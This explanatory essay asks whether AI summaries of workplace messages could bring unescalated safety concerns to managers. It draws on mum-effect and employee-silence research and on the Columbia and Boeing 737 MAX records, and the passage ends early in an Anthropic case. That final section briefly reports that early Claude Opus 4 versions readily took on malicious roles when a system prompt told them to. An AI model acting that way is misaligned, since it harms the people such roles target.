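# Can AI summaries of internal communication surface safety concerns that staff would not escalate?

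## How AI tools read workplace messages, and what they are hoped to reveal

An AI summary of internal communication is a digest, or an answer to a question, that a language model writes from a company's chats, emails, documents or meeting notes. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Vendors sell summary tools mainly as a way to save reading time. But staff also tell each other about problems they never report, and a tool that reads their messages might bring some of those problems to someone who could fix them. The question is whether this would work for safety problems, and whether it would keep working once staff knew about it.

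In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company notices that another team ran a safety test on the wrong version of a model. The results in the release file are for last week's version, but the company is about to ship a newer one. The engineer mentions this to a colleague midway through a chat thread about something else, and the colleague replies that the versions are probably close enough. Neither tells the manager who approves the release.

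The engineer has a safety concern, meaning a belief that a product, model or practice may cause serious harm or breach a safety commitment, but has not escalated it. Escalating a concern means deliberately reporting it to someone with the authority to act on it, so even a worried remark to a colleague of the same rank doesn't count. Surfacing a concern means bringing it to the attention of someone with that authority, whether or not the person who holds it reported it. The concern would surface if the manager happened to scroll through the thread. An AI summary might surface such concerns routinely, perhaps without the engineer's knowledge.

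### From message to summary

Slack, the workplace messaging service Salesforce bought in 2021, explains in its security documentation how it generates AI summaries. Slack's engineers give more detail in *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private*.

When a user asks for a summary or types a question, Slack's software fetches messages using that user's access control list, the record of what the user may open. The tool therefore cannot draw on private channels or direct messages that the user could not read. Slack's ranking models, which are more traditional machine-learning systems, then pick out the messages that look most relevant. The software puts these into a prompt with instructions for summarising them and sends it to a language model on servers under Slack's control. The model writes a summary or answer that only that user sees. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.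 The model retains none of the messages afterwards.

Some answers link to the original messages so that readers can check them, though Slack says only that its responses "may include citations". These links matter for safety concerns because a manager can easily pass over a sentence such as "some questions came up about test results". With a link, the manager can open the message and read what the engineer actually wrote.

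The engineer's remark could be lost before that point. If it is in a private channel that the manager has not joined, the software never fetches it. If the manager asks whether the release is on schedule, the ranking models may score a comment about version numbers as irrelevant. Length is also a constraint, because Slack's engineers note that requests slow down as the prompt grows and that a whole channel can contain a lot of text. Even if the language model receives the remark, it may leave it out of the summary.

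How long a summary is kept depends on its type. Slack does not store conversation summaries or search answers. It keeps recaps, a separate kind of digest, for 90 days, but deletes a recap sooner if a deletion or compliance policy removes a message it drew on. A summary that an automated workflow posts to a channel or document lasts as long as the company's retention settings allow. So if a safety concern appears in the answer to a manager's question, there may be no stored copy months later to show that the manager saw it.

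### Who asks, and for what

The most ordinary use is to summarize a conversation for someone who is already part of it, such as a teammate who comes back from leave and asks what happened in the channel. This does little to advance the engineer's concern if the teammate has no more authority than the engineer. It could do more if the manager also belongs to the channel but rarely reads it, because the summary would then cover messages the manager could have read but didn't.

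AI tools increasingly send such summaries without anyone asking for them. *Anthropic brings AI agents into workplace conversations with Claude Slack tag* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports that Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for its coding tool Claude Code, gave an AI agent access to Gmail so that it would flag messages from important people and post about them on Slack. An agent is a language model that can use software and carry out tasks in several steps. This filter is sensible for a busy executive, but it sorts messages by the sender's rank, so it would probably not flag one from the engineer in the example.

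A leader can also use AI to search messages from across the company. The best-known example is Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who described the practice on the *All-In* podcast. According to Fast Company's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages*, he asks Slackbot, Slack's built-in AI assistant, about the company's top five deals, the three things that most need attention, and "What are my employees upset about?" Benioff said, "all your DMs, all your channels, we're reading that now through the AI". A Salesforce representative later told Business Insider that he had meant public, companywide channels and not private messages.

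The correction fits Slack's documentation better than Benioff's own words do. Under the access rules, a chief executive's Slackbot can read public channels and any private conversations the chief executive belongs to. That is still a lot of material. Salesforce says more than 80,000 of its employees use Slack daily, and its Slackbot also has access to Google Workspace, customer records and internal knowledge bases, within each user's permissions.

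But the access rules describe one product, and an employer's powers are broader. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* points out that administrators' access to private Slack messages is not new. Employers control the data in their workspaces, and many can retain, export and analyse messages, depending on their plan and internal rules, according to Particle.news' *Benioff Says Slack AI Flags Employee Complaints, Raising Privacy Concerns*. A company with those rights could export direct messages and run a different language model over them. Slack's assurance about its AI features describes what Slackbot will show a colleague and is less informative about what the employer can read.

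The Benioff case shows that the head of a large company asks AI such questions about the company's messages and finds the answers useful. It is weak evidence that the answers include safety concerns, because Benioff shared his questions but not the answers. The wording of the questions also matters. The engineer in the example isn't upset, and a search for discontent could easily miss a flat remark about a version number, which looks nothing like a complaint about pay or a reorganisation. To find it, a leader would have to ask something closer to "which test results do people here doubt?", and would already need to suspect that such doubts exist.

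With continuous scanning, nobody has to ask the right question at the right time. Software scans messages as staff write them and raises an alert when one matches set criteria. Walmart, Delta, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks have used the firm Aware to analyse employee messages, according to 2024 CNBC reporting cited by Fast Company. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is a milder version. Bratton, in *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*, describes it as an AI teammate inside group chats that remembers the discussion and flags threads nobody has answered. Administrators decide which data and tools it can reach in each channel. A flag for unanswered threads would probably miss the engineer's thread, because somebody replied "probably close enough".

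A scanning tool's recall is the share of real concerns that it finds, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are real concerns. When real concerns are rare, a tool can have high recall but low precision. Suppose, for illustration, that 80,000 employees each write ten messages a day, and that 20 of those 800,000 messages contain a safety concern. A tool that catches 18 of the 20 has a recall of 90%. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other messages, it raises about 800 false alerts a day, and its precision is roughly 2%. Somebody then has to read more than 800 alerts a day to find the 18 real concerns.

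### Why AI developers have more to summarise

Any large organisation has more messages than its leaders can read. AI developers have an additional reason to rely on summaries, because their AI agents now produce text faster than their staff can read it. The best figures come from a study of its own workforce that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The total hours of all agents, including those that run on their own, had first exceeded employees' hours in March, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account of the study by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

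Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. Wilmers and colleagues also estimate how long employees would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure corresponds to more than six million words and exceeds the 168 hours in a week.

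Outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the study, which came shortly before an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. A company that sells agents has an interest in showing how much they do. The reading-time estimate is less open to this objection than the productivity claims, because it is calculated from a word count and an assumed reading speed. Only a very large error would reduce 424 hours to an amount a person could manage.

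The estimate covers messages written by agents, not by people like the engineer, but both appear in the same channels. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents that "flit through Slack chats" and schedule meetings. As agents post more, human remarks become a smaller share of what anyone would have to read, and reading everything without a summary becomes less realistic. Staff already delegate some of this reading. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that even nontechnical employees at Anthropic have personal agents that monitor their email and compile to-do lists from their messages.

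The same pressure affects where people write. Work in direct messages and unlogged meetings is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace", according to the study that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes a wider trend of growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that AI can harvest. If people comply, more of their passing worries will end up where a tool can read them. But the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and a worry voiced in a meeting leaves nothing to summarise unless a person or software takes notes.

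More summaries do not guarantee that managers will pay better attention. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares AI agents to children who ask for help with the same urgency whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. A manager would have a similar problem with a digest that reported a mislabelled safety test in the same tone as a late expense form.

### The argument in five premises

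The hope that AI summaries could surface what staff do not escalate rests on five premises.

1. Staff hold concerns back. If employees already escalated everything that worried them, a summary would have nothing to add. Research on the mum effect, people's reluctance to pass on bad news compared with good, gives some reason to think that they do not.
2. The concerns are written somewhere the tool can read. The engineer's remark qualifies if it is in a public channel. It does not if the engineer made it over lunch.
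3. The summary keeps them. The ranking models have to select the remark, and the language model has to preserve enough of it for a reader to see that a safety test is in doubt.
4. Staff go on writing them once they know. The usual name for the opposite result is a chilling effect: people say or do less of what is lawful because they think someone is watching.
5. The reader acts. The reader may be a chief executive, a safety team or an outside evaluator with access inside the company, and whoever it is must notice the concern, believe it and have the power to do something about it.

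A concern must get through every step to lead to action, so losses compound. If there are 100 concerns that staff have not escalated, and four in five get through each of the remaining four steps, then 80 exist in readable form, 64 reach the summary, 51 remain after some staff have become more careful, and about 41 lead to action. Four in five is a generous guess for some of these steps. At one in two per step, only about six of the 100 would lead to action.

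A defender of the idea can reply that six is better than none, since we assume that nobody with authority hears about any of the 100 today, and that a cheap tool does not have to catch most of them to be worth running. This is a good reply for the second, third and fifth premises. If a concern was never written down, or the summary omitted it, or the reader ignored it, the company is about where it was before, apart from the risk that leaders take a summary that shows no concerns as proof that nothing is wrong.

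The fourth premise differs from the others because, if it fails, a company can be worse off than it would be without the tool. The engineer's remark reached one colleague, who might have taken it more seriously or repeated it to somebody who did. If the engineer writes nothing because he or she knows management's software reads the thread, the colleague doesn't hear about the test either.

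## Why employees keep safety problems from their superiors

The engineer in the example mentioned the mislabelled safety test to a colleague but not to the manager who approves the release. Psychologists have produced a similar pattern in the laboratory with news unrelated to safety.

### The mum-effect experiments

In 1970 the social psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran the experiment that gave the mum effect its name, short for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". According to *The MUM Effect*, a page by the consultancy The Decision Lab, participants thought they were there to compare deodorants. While they worked, they heard that someone called Glenn Lester, who was not in the room, should phone home at once. Some heard that very good news was waiting for him, others that the news was very bad. Then a confederate of the experimenters walked in, playing Lester. The participants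 had no history with Lester, had not caused the news and had nothing obvious to gain or lose by passing it on, so any difference between the two groups should come from the news itself.

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester there was a message. But while 82% of those with good news told him it was good, only 26% of those with bad news told him it was bad, even after the confederate asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Most people with bad news mentioned the message but left out that it was bad, much as an employee might write in a status report that the team is "looking at the test results" and omit that the results belong to the wrong model.

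Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee varied who received the news. A participant sat in a waiting room with two confederates, one of whom was expecting a message. After both left, an experimenter gave the participant the message, and then one of them returned. When the bystander returned, 85% of participants said that the other person's call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the intended recipient returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. This is the most useful early result for the question of AI summaries because it suggests that people who keep bad news from the person it affects will still tell others. An engineer's safety concern may therefore be common knowledge among peers even if it never reaches the manager.

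The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more cards with favourable messages than with unfavourable ones, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, cites a 1971 study in which workers at an agency for disabled people took longer to communicate that aid had been refused than that it had been granted.

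Dibble also replicated the effect. In one experiment, 165 women each marked another woman's test of "social perception", after the experimenter had secretly swapped the answer sheet for one that scored either 30% or 85%. Women who had to report the low score waited longer before speaking, with no clear difference between friends and strangers. A second experiment, with 114 participants, added a middling score. Hesitation rose steadily as the score fell, so some of the usual gap between good and bad news may come from eagerness to share good news. Dibble puts the typical size of the effect at a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, which is moderate. These experiments measured delay in seconds, so they don't show whether employees would leave a problem unreported.

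### Rival explanations

In a 1975 review, summarised by Head and colleagues, Tesser and Rosen listed six reasons why people might keep quiet about bad news. They may feel guilty about delivering it, or fear that the recipient will think badly of them. They may not want to dampen their own mood or the recipient's. They may prefer to say what the recipient wants to hear, or they may be following norms about whether it is proper to deliver such news.

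Researchers have mostly debated two explanations for people's reluctance to deliver bad news, fear of making a bad impression and concern for the recipient. In the 1980s, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to separate them by changing whether the recipient could see the messenger. Participants had to tell a confederate the result of what looked like an intelligence test. They were slowest when the result was a failure and they believed the test-taker could see them. When they believed they were out of sight, they reported failures about as quickly as successes. Bond and Anderson concluded that the reluctance is a public display, since people who dreaded causing distress would also hesitate when they couldn't be seen.

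Dibble objects that the participants were strangers, who have less reason to care about each other's feelings, and that it is harder to empathise with someone out of sight. A later experiment with 309 participants, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, supports the other explanation, that people privately fear distressing the recipient. Reluctance was greatest for bad news whether the recipient made contact face to face, by text message or by email, which fits this explanation better than the idea that people are performing for an audience. The lost postcards are also hard for Bond and Anderson to explain, because nobody would have known who failed to return one.

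If employees stay silent mainly because they worry about how they will look, a channel that hides who reported the problem should remove much of the silence. It would help much less if they dread the harm the news will do. The evidence is split between these motives, and both probably operate.

Uncertainty about norms has attracted less attention, though it may matter more at work. Think Insights, a consultancy site, notes that participants in the original research varied more in how obliged they felt to pass on bad news than good, which suggests that they were unsure of the rules. The rules were clear in Head and colleagues' own experiment, where students playing middle managers received budget approvals and refusals and were told to pass each one to a subordinate. They chose to deliver bad news in person more often than by memo or telephone, although the experimenters had expected them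 to prefer memos. The sample was small, with about 35 students, and they did not have the option of staying silent. But once they had to deliver bad news, they showed no sign of wanting to avoid the recipient.

### Silence towards superiors

Participants in the early experiments did not work for Glenn Lester, the person the bad news was meant for. *Can we talk?* (Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues, 2021) examines subordinates' reluctance to share bad news with their supervisors, which organisational researchers call the hierarchical mum effect. Its definition covers equivocation as well as withholding, so it includes an employee who reports a problem in words too vague to alarm anyone.

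One early explanation was ambition. In 1962 William Read found that subordinates who most wanted promotion reported least accurately to their superiors (cited in Barndt, 1981, *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*). Later results were mixed. A 1973 study of two occupational groups found more distortion among people with a strong drive to advance and among insecure people. In 1978 Charles O'Reilly found only weak support for the link and judged ambition to be of little importance. A study of four organisations reached the same conclusion.

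The evidence on trust is more consistent. In all four studies of trust that Barndt reviews, subordinates who trusted their superior communicated more openly and accurately. The Decision Lab reports that a 1986 survey of more than 300 public utility employees by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani also found less distortion among those who trusted their supervisors, and more among those who were unsure what their role required. Scrimpshire and colleagues surveyed staff of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks and found that employees who felt empowered withheld less, especially where there was less fixation on the bottom line. These surveys cannot establish causation, because hiding things from a boss may also lead people to trust that boss less.

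Accounts of disasters often cite the mum effect, but they are easy to overinterpret. When the physicist Richard Feynman examined the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers told him the chance of an engine failure was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. NASA's leadership put it at 1 in 100,000. The Decision Lab thinks engineers probably softened their estimates for their bosses, who softened them again. But the figures would look the same if the engineers had reported honestly and managers had not believed them.

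For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise something important with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not. Most of the rest could talk only to certain people or about certain subjects.

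The interviewers did not ask about safety specifically. Employees most often felt unable to raise the performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% of interviewees mentioned. But 35% mentioned problems with how the organisation worked, and 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. A man at a not-for-profit said staff there usually kept quiet about "holes in the research process" when they dealt with project directors, which is close to the engineer's situation.

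Of the 34 people who had kept something from their boss, 26 indicated that others knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Their evidence included remarks that co-workers had made in private. This matches the waiting-room experiment. The hope that AI summaries can surface such concerns depends on employees sharing them with each other, because software cannot find a worry that no one has expressed.

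Employees don't always choose silence deliberately. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, in four studies that began with interviews at a large corporation. A blog post, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five such beliefs from the research. Employees presume that the boss identifies with current practice and will take criticism of it personally, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss, and that speaking up has bad consequences for a career. This kind of silence often feels less like fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness", a phrase from the study quoted in *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, by the trade publisher Ragan.

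Knoll, Neves and colleagues (2022) point out that efforts to overcome silence usually assume that employees deliberately weigh the risks of speaking up against the likely results. A promise that nobody will suffer for raising a concern may do little for someone who never considered raising one. Software that relays concerns might have an advantage in such cases because it does not depend on the employee deciding to speak up.

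### How much goes unreported

The 85% figure in Milliken and colleagues' study is the share of employees who had kept quiet about a concern at least once. The hopeful case for AI summaries depends on the share of concerns that go unreported. An employee who kept quiet once in four years may have raised fifty other problems in that time. The volunteers also knew that the interviews were about speaking to superiors, and the interviewers then asked them for examples of silence. Memory could distort the result in either direction, because people may exaggerate an old grievance or forget the kind of passing doubt that matters here.

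Two sets of role-playing experiments from the 1970s, both of which Barndt describes, measured how much important information subordinates passed on to their supervisors. Independent judges marked in advance which items were important. In O'Reilly and Roberts's study of a simulated personnel department, subordinates passed on 72% of these items. In Boyles and Wicker's study, participants played members of research and development projects and passed on 63% in one experiment and 77% in another. Across the three results, 23% to 37% of the important items did not reach the supervisor.

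Boyles and Wicker's percentages can also be used to estimate how much of the withheld material was important. Of every 100 items available in their first experiment, subordinates passed on 54, and about 45 of those were important. If 45 is 63% of the important items, there were about 71 altogether, which leaves 26 important items among the 46 withheld. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 17 out of 35. Around half of what people withheld was therefore important, compared with more than four-fifths of what they reported. They favored important items but still withheld many of them. O'Reilly and Roberts's subordinates did no better than chance, since they passed on important items at almost the same rate as items in general.

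These figures are the closest thing to an estimate for technical projects, but they are old and come from people acting out roles. The loss could be larger among real engineers, because they have careers to protect, or smaller, because they may care about the product.

The bad news in laboratory studies is also a poor model of a safety doubt. Lester's news was personal and certain, while the engineer's doubt is technical and may turn out to be nothing. Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke (2001), in *Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences*, begin by observing that research on rumours, unlike research on the mum effect, finds people sometimes less reluctant to spread bad news. The definiteness of the consequences may partly explain this difference. In that respect the engineer's doubt is more like a rumour than a family emergency, and the engineer did share it with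 a colleague.

Not every problem is taboo, either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What You Still Can't Say at Work* lists things people probably can't tell their bosses, including that the bosses take most of the credit and that staff distrust key leaders. A remark about a version number is much less dangerous. It is bad news for the manager mainly because it threatens the release date, and the waiting-room result suggests that the engineer would more readily tell someone with no stake in that date.

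All this should lower expectations of how many safety concerns staff hold back, but an organisation where people speak up a lot can still have a problem. A 2021 paper by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, listed in Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, treats voice and silence as distinct behaviours, and one person can do plenty of both. Think Insights similarly says that employees may disclose every small concern and still avoid the few that carry personal or political risk. The first premise therefore seems true in a modest form. Some important concerns do not reach the people who could act on them, and nobody has a good figure for how many of those are about safety.

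### Four causes, and what relaying a concern would change

The reasons people give for silence are fear, futility, loyalty and doubt. Most of Milliken and colleagues' respondents gave more than one. A tool that relays a concern without the employee deciding to raise it informs the manager despite these reasons, but it may not remove them. Employees who still have the same reason to keep a concern from their manager also have a reason to keep it from the tool.

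The consequences employees fear vary in severity. Milliken and colleagues found that 30% of respondents worried about being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% about damaging relationships they relied on, and 22.5% about punishment such as losing a job or promotion. An AI summary that relays the concern helps somewhat with the label, because an engineer who makes a remark to a colleague has not complained to anyone and is harder to call a tattletale. But if the summary links to the original message, the manager can see who wrote it. If the company strips out the names and links, the manager cannot check what the engineer meant, and in a team of six people everyone will guess who wrote it anyway.

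Bond and Anderson's result gives some reason to think that concealment would help, but their participants risked only an awkward moment with a stranger. An engineer who fears losing their job needs to know that management cannot trace the remark, and an employer that controls the message archive would struggle to promise that credibly. For that engineer, the tool only shifts the risk from telling a manager to messaging a friend.

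AI summaries sent to managers might lead people to speak up more. Barndt reports that the organisational theorist Herbert Simon observed that subordinates tend to tell a superior what the superior would find out anyway. An engineer who expects the summary to include a discussion of a safety problem might go to the manager first to explain it properly. Simon's point is an observation, not an experimental result, and the engineer could instead leave no written record of the problem.

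Futility is the belief that speaking up will change nothing. A quarter of Milliken and colleagues' respondents gave it as a reason for staying silent, with remarks such as "what would be the point?" In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence (NYU Stern, *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*). An AI summary can save the employee the effort of speaking up, but if the employee is right about management, managers will be just as indifferent to the summary. Researchers call this failure the deaf effect.

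An AI summary can still help when one person is the obstacle. An accountant told Milliken and colleagues that immediate supervisors had silenced employees who offered solutions, and a summary sent to someone two levels higher would bypass such a supervisor. A summary can also help when many people share a worry but each thinks that one more voice is pointless. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said a woman at an internet consulting firm. A manager can dismiss one remark about a test, but would find it harder to ignore a summary showing that nine people on three teams distrust the results. Their sense that speaking up is pointless will fade only if they then see something change.

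Loyalty is different because the employee is protecting somebody else. A fifth of the respondents kept quiet for fear of upsetting, embarrassing or harming another person. One woman at a financial firm liked her boss and thought that if she went over his head, "he'll feel like I am snitching on him". Anonymity would not help her, since the complaint would hurt her boss just as much. Nor would it help an engineer who wanted to spare the team that ran the wrong test. The relay passes the concern on despite the engineer's choice to keep quiet, and an engineer who learns that a casual remark got a friend into trouble has a good reason to be more careful next time.

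The summary's wording could soften this. A manager can act on "The release file contains results for last week's model" without anyone being blamed. But this works only when the problem can be separated from the person, and the subject respondents most often avoided was somebody's poor performance.

The engineer in the example mostly has doubts. The engineer isn't sure that a week's difference between versions matters, another team ran the test, and the colleague thinks the versions are close enough. Milliken and colleagues have no category for such doubt, although 32.5% of respondents referred to their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank. The belief that one needs solid data before speaking, which Detert and Edmondson identified, would have the same effect. Barndt expects such doubt to be common in projects, where staff rarely know the whole project and so cannot tell which of their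 facts has just become important to someone else.

Relaying is most promising here because the engineer is not trying to hide anything. Nobody has to work out whose job it is to report the mismatch, and the manager may know something the engineer doesn't, such as a change to the newer version's safety training. But the tool passes on the doubt along with the concern, so somebody still has to find out whether the test was valid, and do the same for all the doubts that come to nothing. In the role-playing experiments, about half of the withheld items were unimportant, and the items came from a prepared set of work information. The proportion would be far higher in ordinary workplace chat.

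A company could also reduce some of this doubt without reading anyone's messages. Barndt advises project managers to keep telling staff what kinds of information matter and to reward people who bring it. If there had been a standing instruction to report any mismatch between the version tested and the version released, the engineer would have gone straight to the manager. But a company can only write such an instruction for a problem it has foreseen, and a relay would be most useful for unforeseen problems.

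## Which unreported concerns leave a written trace

The engineer in the example typed the remark about the mislabelled test, so software can read it. Employees keep concerns from their managers in other ways too, and most of these leave less in writing. The table compares five cases for a manager's own AI assistant, which can open only what the manager can, and for software that scans every message the employer holds.

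| What the employee does | What exists in writing | Manager's assistant | Company-wide scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | Nothing, or an unsent draft | Finds nothing | Finds nothing, unless it reads drafts |
| Mentions it aloud | Nothing, unless someone takes notes | Finds it only in notes the manager can open | Finds it in any stored notes |
| Writes it in a private message | The concern in the employee's own words | Finds nothing, unless the manager is in the conversation | Can find it |
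| Writes it in an open channel | The concern in the employee's own words | Can find it | Can find it |
| Reports it in softened form | A mild version in the report, perhaps a blunter one among colleagues | Finds the mild version | Can find both |

Research on whom employees tell does not show how withheld concerns divide among these rows. Most of the people in Milliken and colleagues' interviews who had kept something from a boss indicated that coworkers knew about it, but that probably overstates how many of these concerns would appear in writing. Some of those coworkers may have noticed the problem themselves, and people who share an office can discuss a problem for months without writing about it. In the waiting-room experiment, participants told the bystander aloud. But both studies predate workplace chat, which has since moved some of this talk into writing.

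The share of withheld concerns that anyone writes down is therefore unknown. The best evidence comes from cases where someone later examined the records.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers at NASA and its contractors wrote a great deal about the foam.

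The best-known example is a message that Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, drafted in January 2003 but never sent. He co-chaired the team assessing damage to the space shuttle Columbia, and the team wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. When he learned on 22 January that managers would not ask for the pictures, he wrote that this was "the wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer" and that severe damage in the worst place could "present potentially grave hazards". He printed the draft and showed it to a colleague. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

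A tool that reads only sent messages would have missed the draft, and with it Rocha's opinion of the refusal, but he had already sent most of the technical content. The previous afternoon he had emailed managers in his own engineering directorate to say that, without better pictures, estimates of the damage might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

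The email Rocha did send is the best argument in this case for an AI summary. About sixteen hours after he sent it, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, wanted to know who was asking for pictures and whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. Four managers told her they knew of no official request, and NASA cancelled the inquiry it had already made to the military. Rocha's email would have answered her question. An assistant that searched all of NASA's mail could have found it, but one limited to her own mail could not, because he had not sent it to her.

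Other engineers were worried too. On the same day one wrote to another that "we could get a burn through into the wheel well upon entry". On 28 January Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA centre, asked whether people were "just relegated to crossing their fingers and hoping for the best".

A fair digest would also have had to include the many reassurances. A contractor's manager described the panels on the wing's edge as "extremely resilient". A tile specialist wrote that the hit "should not be a problem", and a flight director told the crew there was "absolutely no concern for entry". By 26 January Rocha himself had accepted the team's analysis and reported that it showed no threat to the flight. The next day a manager called in several engineers, who all agreed, although most of the structural engineers still wanted photographs.

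What a summary showed would therefore have depended on when it was written. A summary from 22 January could have shown an open dispute, while one from 27 January could have accurately reported that the engineers had signed off. By then they had largely stopped asking for the pictures. A NASA presentation describes the dilemma they faced after the refusal, including whether to "stand down our concerns".

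Columbia also shows how a concern weakens as it is reported upward. At 7 a.m. on 24 January the damage team told Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room, that its analysis showed no safety problem but was very uncertain. The engineers did not know exactly where the foam had hit, and they had used a formula tested only on debris hundreds of times smaller. An hour later McCormack summarised this aloud for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham restated his conclusion as a matter of replacing tiles after landing. The official minutes did not mention the foam, so an AI summary of them would have missed it, but a summary of a full transcript could have kept the uncertainty.

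Some of this reached Ham directly. On 22 January she asked colleagues whether they could say that lost foam never endangered the shuttle. Lambert Austin, a senior NASA engineer, answered "NO" and listed the places where foam could do critical damage. A summary would have added little to that reply.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings, which caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

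Boeing gave congressional investigators about 150 pages of emails and instant messages in December 2019 and published them the following month, according to Aviation Week's *House Lawmakers Assail Boeing Following Latest Email Dump* (2020). In one message, reported by Good Morning America, an employee wrote that the plane was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes other messages about the flight simulators used to train pilots. In February 2018 an employee asked a colleague whether they would put their family on an aircraft whose pilots had trained on a MAX simulator, and both said they would not. In May another complained that managers were "ploughing forward regardless of the danger".

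These messages are good evidence for the second premise because they show that people will write bluntly to each other on company systems. They are weaker evidence that the concerns had gone unreported. Staff had logged 180 discrepancy reports on the simulator at one site near London, and an employee who criticised the schedule wrote that they had objected to the plan "repeatedly since day 1". Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, described employees as "sounding alarms internally" in *Chair DeFazio’s Statement on Newly-Released Boeing Emails* (2020).

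The angriest messages were also mostly about problems other than the flaw that brought the planes down. The remark about clowns followed a complaint about the flight management computer, a different system. Good Morning America reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, called the tone of some messages disappointing but found no new safety risks in them.

The messages about MCAS itself were mild. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures", or whether the software did some checking. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his adjustments, the same engineer recommended looking into it further. In another email that week, an employee asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", which it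 did not do in either crash. When an engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague said it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight the software and end up badly out of trim. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided there was "no need to redesign".

A tool that ranked messages by how upset they sounded would have put the message about clowns near the top and the question about the sensor near the bottom. Even a careful summary might have left out the question, because colleagues had answered it and it was closed at a meeting.

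An AI tool might have done better by connecting documents that different people wrote at different times. According to a Boeing engineering record from July 2015, the result was "catastrophic" if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the plane's horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A manager who saw these facts alongside the emails about the sensor would have had reason to ask whether a crew could cope with a false reading. But the tool would have had to bring them together unprompted and treat the engineers' reassurances as open to doubt.

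The messages also described things that senior people said they had not known about. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, pressed airlines not to give their pilots simulator training, and boasted in an instant message that he had "jedi mind tricked" one airline. The two executives who had led the MAX programme told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that they had not known about these efforts. Forkner reported through a different part of the company. The executives could have learned of the practice from a company-wide search, even if nobody had expressed a worry about it.

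### The missing training data for Claude Opus 4

A smaller case, at the AI developer Anthropic, ended well. Before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, early versions readily took on malicious roles when instructed to in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The problem persisted even after a good deal of safety training.

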